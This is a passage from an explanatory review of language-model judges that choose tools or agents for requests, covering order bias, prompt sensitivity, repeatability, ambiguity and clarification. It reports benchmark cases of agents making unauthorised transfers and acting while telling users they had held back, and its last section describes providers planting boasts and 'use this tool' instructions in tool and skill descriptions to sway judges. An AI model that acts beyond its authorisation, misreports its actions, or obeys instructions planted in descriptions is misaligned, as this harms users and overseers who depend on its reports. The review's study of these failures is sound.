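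This is a good result for a marketplace of interchangeable weather services, but the fairness appears only over many requests. The choice for any one request is now random, so repeating the request will often produce a different provider. That is acceptable only if every tool that passes the filter is adequate for the task. The ledger checker can do only half of the owner's job, but if the filter let it through, it would be as likely to be chosen as the bookkeeping agent.

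Both papers also suggest shuffling the list, which takes no extra work. Shuffling keeps any one provider from always benefiting from the top position, but the verdict the owner gets may still depend on the order. To check this, the system has to ask the judge at least twice, with the list in different orders. If the verdicts disagree, the owner learns that the judge does not consistently favor one option, which is more useful than either verdict alone.

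### Rewording the instructions

The judge's instructions can also be worded in several ways that seem equally good. Blankenstein and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with three versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the request): the original, a lightly reworded version, and one with a different structure. In some groups of tools, each tool's share of the selections barely changed between versions, while in others the shares changed radically. The model was biased under all three versions, but partly towards different tools.

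Details that no developer would think to check may matter. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) measures how often models call an available tool in tasks about graphs and molecules. On the graph tasks, Qwen2.5 72B almost never called the tool under one wording of the prompt and almost always called it under another, a range of 99 percentage points. The wordings differed in a clause about the format of the output. When every wording ended in the same sentence instead, the range fell to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 69 points to 9. The clause did not fully explain the variation for every model, since Phi-4's range hardly changed and Qwen3 8B's rose from 10 points to 21. Moving the tool's description into the system prompt also shifted the highest calling rates by 24 to 51 points.

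That experiment concerns whether a model uses a tool at all, not which of several tools it uses. It still gives a reason to be suspicious of comparisons between judges that had different prompts, because an apparent difference between the judges may come from the prompts. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) makes this point about a standard tool-calling benchmark, where a few extra sentences in the system prompt improved results at least as much as some forms of further training. The researchers wrote those sentences to help the model, so this wasn't a test of harmless rewording.

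### Judges that repeat themselves and still depend on order

Much larger studies have tested judges that grade written answers. We can only infer that their findings apply to choosing tools, because a judge of tools reads a description of what each tool is supposed to do rather than finished work, and often has more than two options. But both tasks use the same general-purpose models with similar prompts, so the weaknesses probably persist when the models read agent cards instead of answers.

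Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on pairs of answers. With 17 of the models, they repeated each comparison three to five times and also swapped the order of the answers. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The order flip rate is the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changed the verdict. The table shows results for five of the judges on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, with labels showing which answer is correct. The last column gives Cohen's kappa for each judge's agreement with those labels.

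| Judge | Repeatability | Order flip rate | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% | 0.606 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.892 | 25.3% | 0.283 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro are about equally repeatable, but swapping the order of the answers changes more than a third of Qwen's verdicts and one in fifty of Gemini's. Qwen's high repeatability therefore means only that its position bias is the same on every run.

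The low flip rates for Gemini and Opus show that language-model judges don't have to be strongly affected by order. Flip rates were higher on harder questions for 13 of the 17 judges, and the average rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench, a collection of general conversations, to 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues ran everything at temperature 0 and turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so a judge that reasons at length before answering could do better or worse on either measure.

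A judge can also repeat its scores consistently and still score badly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, yet their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters. The human raters agreed almost completely, so disagreement among them can't explain the low correlations.

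A steady average can also hide changes in individual verdicts. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, a judge graded the same recorded runs of two agents three times. Each agent's success rate moved by less than two percentage points, and their ranking stayed the same. That is steady enough for comparing agents over a whole benchmark, but individual verdicts may still have changed, because a run regraded from failure to success can cancel out one regraded the other way. The owner of the firm has only one request, so she depends on a single verdict.

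### Why published figures for repeatability differ so much

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question, at temperature 1.0. A single verdict matched the judge's most common verdict on that question 86% of the time. On the median question, only 4% or 6% of verdicts differed from the most common one, depending on the judge, but on eight of the 29 questions more than 20% did.

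The average is higher because the answers were deliberately close in quality, with mean scores above 9 out of 10, and because Yagubyan shuffled their order between trials. The 14% of verdicts that deviated probably reflect some order effects as well as chance.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports much lower consistency on MT-Bench than the study by Norman and colleagues, where the average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.944. Over three runs, alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

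Some of the gap from the 86% comes from how agreement is measured. If each run matches the usual verdict 86% of the time, three independent runs will all agree in about 64% of cases, or somewhat more if the instability is concentrated in a few questions. That is close to Qwen3's 61.3%. Alpha also subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so it is usually lower than a plain percentage. Haldar and Hockenmaier's version counts a switch from one answer to the other as worse than a switch to a tie.

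The scale can't explain the contrast with Norman and colleagues, who also used alpha. The models can't explain much of it either, because Norman and colleagues measured 0.954 for Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of the Llama model that got 0.265, and 0.992 for a Qwen 3 model with a quarter as many parameters as Qwen3-32B. The procedures differed more. Norman and colleagues used temperature 0 and suppressed reasoning, while Haldar and Hockenmaier left random sampling on and used reasoning models for two of their three judges. In such models, a random difference early in the reasoning can lead to a different verdict. Haldar and Hockenmaier also selected conversations differently, keeping only the 761 with at least two human ratings.

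Temperature is probably the most important of these causes, though no experiment separates them. When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons at temperature 0, the share of deviating verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The share didn't reach zero, probably because of small numerical differences in how the provider's computers process requests.

Temperature 0 is therefore a simple way to get a repeatable answer, but it hides how close the decision was. Haldar and Hockenmaier also tested whether it gives a better answer, using judges that had to say whether summaries were faithful to the original articles. Accuracy at temperature 0 was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points below the average for a single sampled run, which is too small a difference to mean much. A majority vote over three sampled runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points above that average. Voting helps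 here because some of the errors are random, and random errors on separate runs tend to be outvoted.

However, a vote may need many runs. In Yagubyan's data, three runs were enough to match the 50-run majority 90% of the time on average, and 11 runs were enough for 95%. For the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs. These are the close cases, where help is most needed.

### A different judge, or the same judge after an update

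Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%. This figure is more worrying than the 86% because each majority came from 50 runs, which removed most of the chance variation. The remaining disagreement was mainly a difference between the judges, even though both came from the same company. In three of the seven disagreements, one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner.

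Rewording the prompt had an effect of about the same size. On ten of the questions, Yagubyan compared two wordings of the same prompt, running each 20 times. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Chance would explain only a small part of that, because the majority verdict from 20 runs matched the one from 50 runs about 97% of the time. With only ten questions, though, the true rate could be much higher or lower than 25%.

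Results on tool choice suggest some caution about trusting an answer because two judges agree on it. Blankenstein and colleagues found that five of their seven models, from five different companies, tended to favour the same tools. Two judges may agree because both correctly identified a suitable candidate or because both favour the same kind of description. Judges also differ in how well they detect manipulative descriptions, so the choice of model matters for security.

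There is also no general ranking from which to pick the best judge. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A firm that chose it for its MT-Bench result would have had one of the weakest judges tested for questions with a correct answer. Matching tools to requests differs more from either benchmark than the two benchmarks differ from each other.

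The judge can also change without anyone at the firm choosing a new one. Blankenstein and colleagues noticed unusually large variation in DeepSeek's choices and traced it to a web address that always serves the latest version of the model. The model's developer had updated it between runs without notice, so they had to repeat the experiment.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

The clearest measurements of how judges differ come from a preregistered audit of essay grading, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), in which 12 models scored 2,377 student essays at least three times each. The main set was 977 Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored these essays 30 points above the human reference, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below it. The human scores came from websites for practice essays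 and may be inaccurate, but the 219-point gap between the two judges doesn't depend on them. All 12 judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a correlation would not have revealed the difference in severity.

We can think of a score as the sum of four parts: the quality of the essay, the judge's general severity, the judge's particular reaction to that essay or topic, and chance. If the system averages k independent runs of one judge, the variance that comes from judging is

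σ²(severity) + σ²(reaction) + σ²(chance) / k

Averaging more runs reduces only the last term, chance. In Sunkavalli's main set, severity contributed 4,048 to the total of 9,641, particular reactions 3,716 and chance 1,877. Averaging five runs would reduce the total by 16%, to about 8,139, and no number of runs could reduce it by more than about a fifth.

Severity also varied with the model version. All five version changes in the audit shifted the scores by more than chance could explain. Scores fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. Rewording the scoring instructions barely changed the judges' order of severity in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English.

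Calibration reduced the systematic error more than repetition could. In a follow-up that was not preregistered, Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to estimate each judge's average deviation, then subtracted it from the judge's other scores. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160, and calibrating on just ten essays reduced it to 167. The effect on pass/fail decisions at a pass mark of 600 was larger. Before calibration, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

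If judges of tools differed in severity as much as these judges of essays, a candidate that got 0.78 from the most lenient judge could get 0.56 from the most severe. With an admission threshold of 0.70, the choice of judge would then determine whether the candidate was admitted, even though neither the candidate nor the request had changed.

Even with a single judge, chance can decide whether an agent near the threshold passes. Suppose a second bookkeeping agent's scores have a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.05. That much variation is plausible, since repeated scores for the same answer in *The Coin Flip Judge?* had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.70 is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4 standard deviations below the mean, so the agent falls short of it on about 34% of single runs.

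Averaging five independent runs shrinks the standard deviation to 0.05 / √5, or about 0.022. The threshold is now 0.89 standard deviations below the mean, so the agent scores below it about 19% of the time. Getting this below 5% would take 17 runs. Runs at temperature 0 would not help, because they mostly return the same number.

The same arithmetic applies to ranking. In the invented run from the start, the first bookkeeping agent led the ledger checker by 0.82 to 0.78. If those were the true means and each score varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the checker would score higher in about 29% of single runs, and about 10% of the time if the system averaged five runs.

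All of this assumes that the mean score is right. Suppose the judge scores the second bookkeeping agent 0.03 too low, perhaps because the agent always appears last in the list. Its scores then vary around 0.69 instead of 0.72, and a single run excludes it 58% of the time. Averaging five runs raises that to 67%, and averaging a hundred raises it to 98%.

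## What happens when the request is ambiguous or incomplete?

A request to "fix any errors" can mean reporting them, correcting the ledger or paying a supplier, and each reading has a different best candidate. Consistent scoring doesn't remove this ambiguity. A judge that gives each candidate a single score has to resolve it, but the score doesn't show how it did so.

Suppose that the judge scored every candidate separately on each reading and thought a correction the likeliest. These figures are invented:

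| What "fix" means | Probability | Ledger checker | Bookkeeping agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the ledger | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Report the errors | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Pay what the firm owes | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Weighted average | | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

For each reading of the request, at least one candidate scores 0.90 or higher. But if the judge averages each candidate's scores across the readings, all three fall below the admission threshold of 0.7. If it scores only the most likely reading, the bookkeeping agent gets 0.90 and looks like a safe choice, although there is an even chance that the owner wanted something else. Both methods are defensible, but nobody can tell from the score alone which one the judge used.

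### Ambiguous, incomplete and impossible requests

A request can also have a clear goal but lack a detail. If the owner wants the ledger corrected, the bookkeeping agent is the right choice, but the request doesn't specify which record to use when an invoice and the bank statement disagree. She, Liang and Kang (2026) point out in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* that whether a request is underspecified depends on the context as well as the wording. With a house rule to always use the bank statement, the agent wouldn't need to ask the owner.

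She and colleagues also distinguish choosing the wrong tool from misinterpreting the request. An agent that sends Daniel $30 when the user wanted to request $30 from him has chosen the wrong tool. If the user tells the agent to "handle" a payment request and the agent pays it, the tool fits one reading of the instruction, but the user may have wanted to reject the request or just hear about it. Checking whether the tool fits the instruction would not catch this error.

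Some requests are clear and complete, but no candidate can satisfy them. Suppose the owner adds that the ledger errors must be fixed tonight and that nobody may touch the ledger until her accountant, who is away, has reviewed the changes. Asking what she meant won't help. She has to give up one of the conditions, and which one she should give up depends on her priorities.

*AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tested whether small language models can work out such priorities. In 122 searches by simulated car buyers, no car in the catalogue met all the conditions, and the agent had to infer from the conversation which condition mattered least. The best method relaxed the right condition 56% of the time, while picking at random would succeed in about a third of cases across the whole benchmark. A matching system can easily make this choice by accident, because lowering the admission threshold until a candidate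 passes amounts to dropping a condition without saying which.

### Sensible plans for the wrong goal

Suresh Babu and Shukla (2026), in *GIST-CMTF*, measured how often agents competently pursue a goal the user never had. They wrote 120 tasks involving calendars, email, files and similar services, and tested seven models on each. Forty of the requests were ambiguous, such as "take care of this email", which could mean summarising, answering, archiving or deleting it.

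Suresh Babu and Shukla tested a system that inferred the most likely goal and then showed the model only the next tool needed to reach it. On ambiguous requests, 46.8% of runs ended at the wrong goal. The researchers then added a check before the choice of tool. If confidence in the top goal was low, or the second goal came close, the system asked the user instead. This cut wrong-goal runs to 2.1%, but the system also asked needless questions in 16.8% of runs with clear requests.

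The comparison probably overstates how much a capable model needs the extra check. With all 32 tools visible from the start, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 97.5% of the 120 tasks. Committing to the most likely goal first reduced this to 88.3%, while the version with the check reached 100%. Weaker models did need the check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 29.2% with all the tools visible to 98.3% with the check. The tasks were also synthetic, and real users may give unclear answers.

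If the firm's judge can only score candidates, it is in much the same position as the system that had to commit to a goal. It must also have the option to ask the owner, however capable the model is.

### Do agents ask, assume or fail to notice?

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied incomplete requests to research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. To see what people leave out, they collected two weeks of questions from three junior researchers and compared the first version of each question with the last. In the 176 cases where the researcher had added information, 45% of the first versions lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer.

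Wen and colleagues then had a model remove the same kinds of information from the questions in three benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. They gave three agents both the complete and the shortened questions, without warning the agents that information might be missing. The table shows what the agents did when all three kinds of information were missing. Each range covers the three benchmarks.

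| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi-DR | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The answers met far fewer of the original question's requirements, with scores falling by 26% to 65% depending on the agent and the benchmark. But for the two agents that cite sources, the citations supported the claims about as often as before, so a user who checked the references would not have noticed that the report answered a different question.

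"No sign of noticing" is a harsh label for some of these runs. One question originally asked about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy with an inhaled drug. With the mention of the tonsillectomy removed, it was still a reasonable question about bleeding in general, and nothing in it suggested that a phrase was missing. DR Tulu's answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The public version of DR Tulu also can't continue a conversation, so asking for clarification would have been of little use. A judge handling the owner's request has more clues that it is ambiguous, because the three candidates suggest three possible meanings of "fix".

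Stating an assumption did not reliably help. In three of the four conditions, runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than runs in which the agent noticed nothing. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm, because agents may notice mainly large gaps, as Wen and colleagues suggest. A stated assumption is also more useful if the user reads it before the agent does something that is hard to undo. The user can reject a report that starts from the wrong assumption, but learning of the assumption is little help after the agent has wrongly paid a supplier.

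### Do agents hold back when they should?

An agent that always asks would never act on a wrong reading of a request, so a fair test also has to penalise needless caution. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair has a task the agent should carry out and a version in which one change to the request, the tools or the data means the agent has to refuse or ask instead. The agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing between them at random can't average more than 25%.

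The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined. Three of the benchmark's eight categories correspond closely to the problems with the owner's request. Of these three, the models did best when the tools were insufficient for the task, with an average accuracy of 67%, compared with 51% when a detail was missing and 39% when the requested action was ambiguous.

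About 40% of the runs that called for restraint failed, but this overstates the harm, because in 17.8% of these runs the agent took no critical action and failed only because it neither explained why nor asked a question. In another 19.7%, it went ahead, and in 2.6% it acted and then told the user it had held back. The last group is small but worrying, because the owner would have to read the log of tool calls to discover that the agent had acted.

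The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly on 58.5% of tasks that involved such an action and 61.8% of tasks that involved only getting information. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing, then made unauthorised transfers of $500 anyway. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

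These models date from May 2026 or earlier, and each attempted each task only once. Newer models may well do better, but restraint did not improve in every model family. It improved across successive Claude and Gemini models, but declined in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families as task completion improved. A firm that upgrades its judge because the new model completes more tasks would need to test restraint separately.

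### Choosing a question by expected information gain

Asking takes the owner's time, so the system needs a way to decide whether a question is worth asking. One approach measures uncertainty by *entropy*. If reading k has probability pₖ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

It is zero when one reading is certain, and highest when all readings are equally likely. The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy afterwards, weighted by how likely each answer is:

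gain(Q) = H(before) − Σₐ P(a | Q) × H(after answer a)

With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for correcting, reporting and paying, the entropy is 1.49 bits. Suppose the owner always answers clearly. The question "Should the ledger be changed?" has an even chance of a yes, which would show that she wants the correction. A no leaves reporting at 0.6 and paying at 0.4, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.49 bits, so the question provides 1.00 bit of information. "Should any money be sent?" provides only 0.72 bits because the answer is probably no, which leaves both correcting and reporting possible. Offering all three options provides the full 1.49 bits, and asking which month she means provides none because she has already said.

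By this measure, the question about the ledger is better than the one about money. The owner might well disagree, because an unwanted payment is much harder to reverse than an unwanted ledger entry. Information gain is a good way to find an informative question, but it treats all misreadings as equally bad. Deciding whether to act without asking also requires knowing how much harm each mistake would do.

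The calculation is easy with three readings but impractical when the user could want almost anything. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small model to ask useful questions without calculating the gain each time. During training, a simulated user answered each question, but gave details only if the question was specific and relevant. The reward was the change in the log-probability that the model assigned to a written statement of the user's true goal, averaged over its tokens. A question that raised this probability earned a positive reward, a distracting question could earn a negative one, and asking no question earned zero.

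They tested this on a version of τ-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with vague user requests. The test had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and the small model had trained only on retail tasks. With the small model, average success across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked 1.2 questions per task and added 0.3 steps. An untrained model with almost five times as many parameters asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered success, to 23.0%.

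The gain is modest, and most of it came from the airline tasks, where 5.4 points amount to fewer than three tasks per agent. Better questions could not have helped one of the agents, Qwen3-8B, much more. It succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with vague requests, 17.8% with the trained questioner and 18% when it had the user's full instructions from the start. Missing information therefore caused only a small share of its failures, and the questions prevented nearly all of those.

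The method has two drawbacks for the firm. First, training requires the user's true goal, which Deng and colleagues had because the tasks were simulated. Second, the questioner acts only after the agent has called a tool and received the result. That is fine after a failed search, but too late if the first call sends a payment.

### When more questions stop helping

Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of questions. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at an intermediate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits.

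Software tasks show more clearly why extra questions can be useless. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 remove some of the information from real reports of software problems, then let a questioner ask a simulated user questions before a coding agent began work. The agent succeeded if its fix passed the project's tests. The same agent worked on all 250 test problems in every condition, so differences in its success come from the questions.

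| Who asked the questions | Questions per task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Small trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model recovered three quarters of the performance lost to missing information, while asking 41% fewer questions than GPT-5. Its advantage came mainly from asking for more useful information. Error messages and other details of the failure were most strongly associated with success, and 26% of the trained model's questions were about them, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

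As the number of questions grew, success levelled off and the share that the user could answer fell. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also trained a version without a reward for answerable questions. It asked 2.5 questions per task, but the agent succeeded only 24.4% of the time, hardly better than with no questions. The owner can probably say whether she wants the supplier paid, but probably not which matching tolerance the bookkeeping agent should use. Asking her about the tolerance uses up patience that the system may need for the question about payment.

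The study doesn't measure how much the questions annoy users, since a simulated user never loses patience. In a real firm, the best number of questions is probably lower than these experiments suggest, because an owner who gets too many may start approving everything without reading it.

### The Liquid Interface Protocol's entropy rule

The protocol that supplied the formal judge in *Liquid Interfaces* also has a rule for deciding when a request has become clear enough to act on. Correa de Sá and colleagues start from the entropy H₀ at the beginning of the negotiation and choose a number τ between 0 and 1, the fraction of that entropy that the negotiation must remove. Entropy must therefore fall to

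H_max = (1 − τ) × H₀

or below within a set number of steps. Otherwise the protocol stops negotiating freely and turns to a fallback.

With τ = 0.5, the entropy of the owner's request starts at 1.49 bits and has to fall to 0.74. Suppose the system asks whether she wants money sent and she replies, "No, just get the books right." The judge now assigns a probability of 0.9 to correcting the ledger and 0.1 to reporting the errors, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. This is a 68% drop, so the request passes and the bookkeeping agent can start work once the parties have agreed on terms.

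The rule is attractive because it makes the system check its understanding before it acts. But the probabilities come from a language model, and the paper doesn't say how to obtain them or test their accuracy. If the model is right only 60% of the time when it reports 0.9, the true uncertainty is much larger than 0.47 bits. A judge whose scores shift when someone rewords its instructions may produce equally unstable probabilities, so the same request could pass under one wording of the instructions and fail under another.

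Entropy also doesn't depend on which reading the judge considers most likely. If the judge had misunderstood the owner and given 0.9 to paying the supplier, the entropy would still be 0.47 bits and the request would still pass. The rule also treats a 10% chance that she only wanted a report the same as a 10% chance that she did not want a transfer, even though the first is tolerable and the second may not be.

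Requiring a fractional reduction causes a further problem, because a request that starts out clear has to become clearer still. Take two requests, each with two readings left at the end:

| Starting point | Starting entropy | Must fall to | Confidence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 1.49 bits | 0.74 bits | About 79% |
| Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.29 bits | 0.14 bits | About 98% |

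The protocol lets the vague request go ahead when the judge is 79% sure, but blocks the clear one even when the judge is 95% sure. A related, stricter rule counts a step as valid only if it reduces entropy. A completely clear request has no entropy left to remove, so no step could satisfy the rule. The rule also penalises useful information that makes the judge less certain. If the judge is 95% sure that the owner wants corrections and she then mentions that some suppliers are still waiting for their money, the judge should become less sure, but the protocol would count that exchange as a failure.

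A fixed ceiling on entropy would treat the two requests alike, and Correa de Sá and colleagues allow safety policies to base τ on a minimum level of confidence. But their paper uses τ both as a fraction of entropy to remove and as a confidence level that the negotiation must exceed, so two developers could follow it and build different rules. A fixed ceiling would still depend on the model's probabilities and ignore the consequences of each reading.

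The first fallback, *recursive simplification*, retries the negotiation with a smaller goal or more context. For the firm, a natural smaller goal is "Reconcile last month's supplier payments", which the ledger checker can do without changing anything. The owner could then use the list to decide what "fix" should mean for each item. This is probably the best outcome available, but the protocol has no rule for which part of the request to drop, so a system could also simplify the goal by keeping "fix any errors" and dropping the reconciliation.

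The second fallback, *solidification*, replaces free text with a small vocabulary that the parties agreed on in advance. The firm might define three actions, "list mismatches", "post correction" and "send payment", each with required fields. This restores much of the predictability of the older formal matching systems. But someone still has to choose among the three actions, and if the same judge translates the owner's sentence into one of them, it is still guessing what she wanted. The fallback works only if the owner makes the choice or the system defaults to the action that changes nothing, "list mismatches".

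### When informed people disagree about the right match

Ambiguous or incomplete requests make it harder to measure whether a judge is right. Suppose the firm asks three accountants which candidate should get the original request. Two pick the bookkeeping agent and one picks the ledger checker. The majority answer is usually treated as correct, so a judge that picks the checker gets no credit, even if all three accountants would have accepted either choice.

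In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine this problem for judges that rate text. They propose letting people mark every answer they consider reasonable instead of making them choose one. When forced to choose, people and models may break ties differently. If both find yes and no reasonable, but people usually say yes and the model usually says no, they will seem to disagree although they see the cases the same way. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the one that looked best under the usual procedure performed 34% worse than the one they selected by taking several reasonable answers into account.

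Disagreement among human raters can also make a judge look better than it is. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-examined three studies of judges that rate code and the text programmers write about it. In one study, six people had scored 400 descriptions of software changes. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the descriptions for how well they stated what had changed. The original studies compared the judge with the median human score but compared the people with one another. This gave the judge an advantage, because the median is steadier than any one person's score. He, Shan and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the others. Overall, the best judge from each study then agreed with the panel less well than a person did.

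Some model judges had appeared to outperform people on the most disputed items. For code summaries, a person put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage, so the advantage came from selecting items on which the other raters disagreed. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve the results.

Neither study tested tool choice, but their methods would carry over fairly easily. The accountants could mark every candidate they would accept for the request as written, and the firm could count the judge's choice as right if it is in that set. The firm should report disputed requests separately and compare the judge's performance on them with that of an accountant left out of the panel. Asking the accountants why they differ would also help. If one thought "fix" meant a report and another thought it meant a correction, the judge should have asked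 the owner, and it should lose credit for confidently picking either candidate. If they agreed on the meaning but differed over whether software should edit the books unsupervised, the firm would need a policy, because clarifying the wording would not settle the disagreement.

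## Can a provider win more work by rewording its description?

A provider can win more work by rewording its description, and often much more. One added sentence can make a model choose a tool several times as often as an identical competitor. Most experiments use tools that can do the same job, so the user loses nothing whichever one the model chooses. Wording that leads a model to choose an agent that can't do the job is a greater risk to the user, but there is less evidence on it.

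### True claims, false claims and instructions

Suppose the payments agent's provider wants the judge to choose its agent for the owner's request. The provider could describe the agent favourably but truthfully, for example by mentioning that it matches every transfer to an invoice. It could claim an ability the agent lacks, such as correcting ledger entries. Or it could include an instruction telling the judge to prefer this agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents choose restaurants for customers, makes a similar distinction between persuasion, fake credentials and planted instructions.

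A true claim, a false claim and an instruction to the judge can each win a provider more work, because the judge has little besides text to go on. A true claim is good evidence and should influence the judge, but a false claim looks just like it. An instruction can work because the model receives the developer's rules, the owner's request and the providers' descriptions as one stretch of text, and it has been trained to follow instructions. It may therefore obey a provider's sentence that it should treat as advertising.

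A lot of advertising is neither true nor clearly false, because nobody can check claims such as a bookkeeping agent being "world-class". Many of the sentences researchers have tested are boasts like this, or combine a boast with an instruction.

The best evidence on truthful rewording comes from a study of online shopping. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed AI agents eight products at a time. A second model then rewrote one product's description, with instructions to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. The product's market share, measured over 200 purchases before the change and 200 after it, rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was statistically significant in 6 of the 24 combinations of product category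 and buyer, where the share rose by 9 to 24 points. Models don't always follow instructions to stay truthful, so some of these gains may have come from claims that weren't strictly true.

### What one sentence can do

For tools, the effects are much larger. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, took 258 requests from a standard benchmark, each with one tool that could meet it, and added a second tool that differed only in its description. They ran every pair in both orders to cancel out the models' preference for the first tool listed. The table shows the ratio of each model's correct uses of the edited tool to its correct uses of the original. An edit with no effect would give a ratio of 1.

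| What the edit added | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the best tool, with an instruction to use it | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claim to be the best tool | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Instruction to use the tool | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Famous company or person as developer or supporter | 1.1–1.4 | about 1.0 |
| Popularity figures | 1.1–1.3 | about 1.0 |
| Greater length | 1.3 | 1.0 |
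| Usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Several of these combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The boast and the instruction each worked alone and worked better together. Usage examples, which the Model Context Protocol recommends because they help a model use a tool properly, did far less to get a tool chosen than an empty claim to be the best.

The study's main reported result, a more than tenfold increase in usage, came from the combined edits, but it doesn't hold for models in general. Faghih and colleagues had chosen the edits that worked best on these two models. Across ten models, the combined version was used correctly in 56% of cases and the original in 18%, a ratio of about 3. The sentence with both a boast and an instruction had a larger effect on its own, at 82% to 7%, or about 11 to 1. It was most effective on o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, which never used the original tool correctly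 when the other description contained this sentence. Reasoning didn't prevent the problem in this case, though a result from one model isn't enough to show that reasoning makes it worse.

Editing a skill file's description can also make an agent more likely to choose that skill. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, added one sentence to the descriptions of 100 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and had an agent choose between each original and its edited copy. They tried four kinds of sentence with five requests per skill, which gave 2,000 choices for each of four models. On average, the models chose the edited copy 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the added sentence had no effect.

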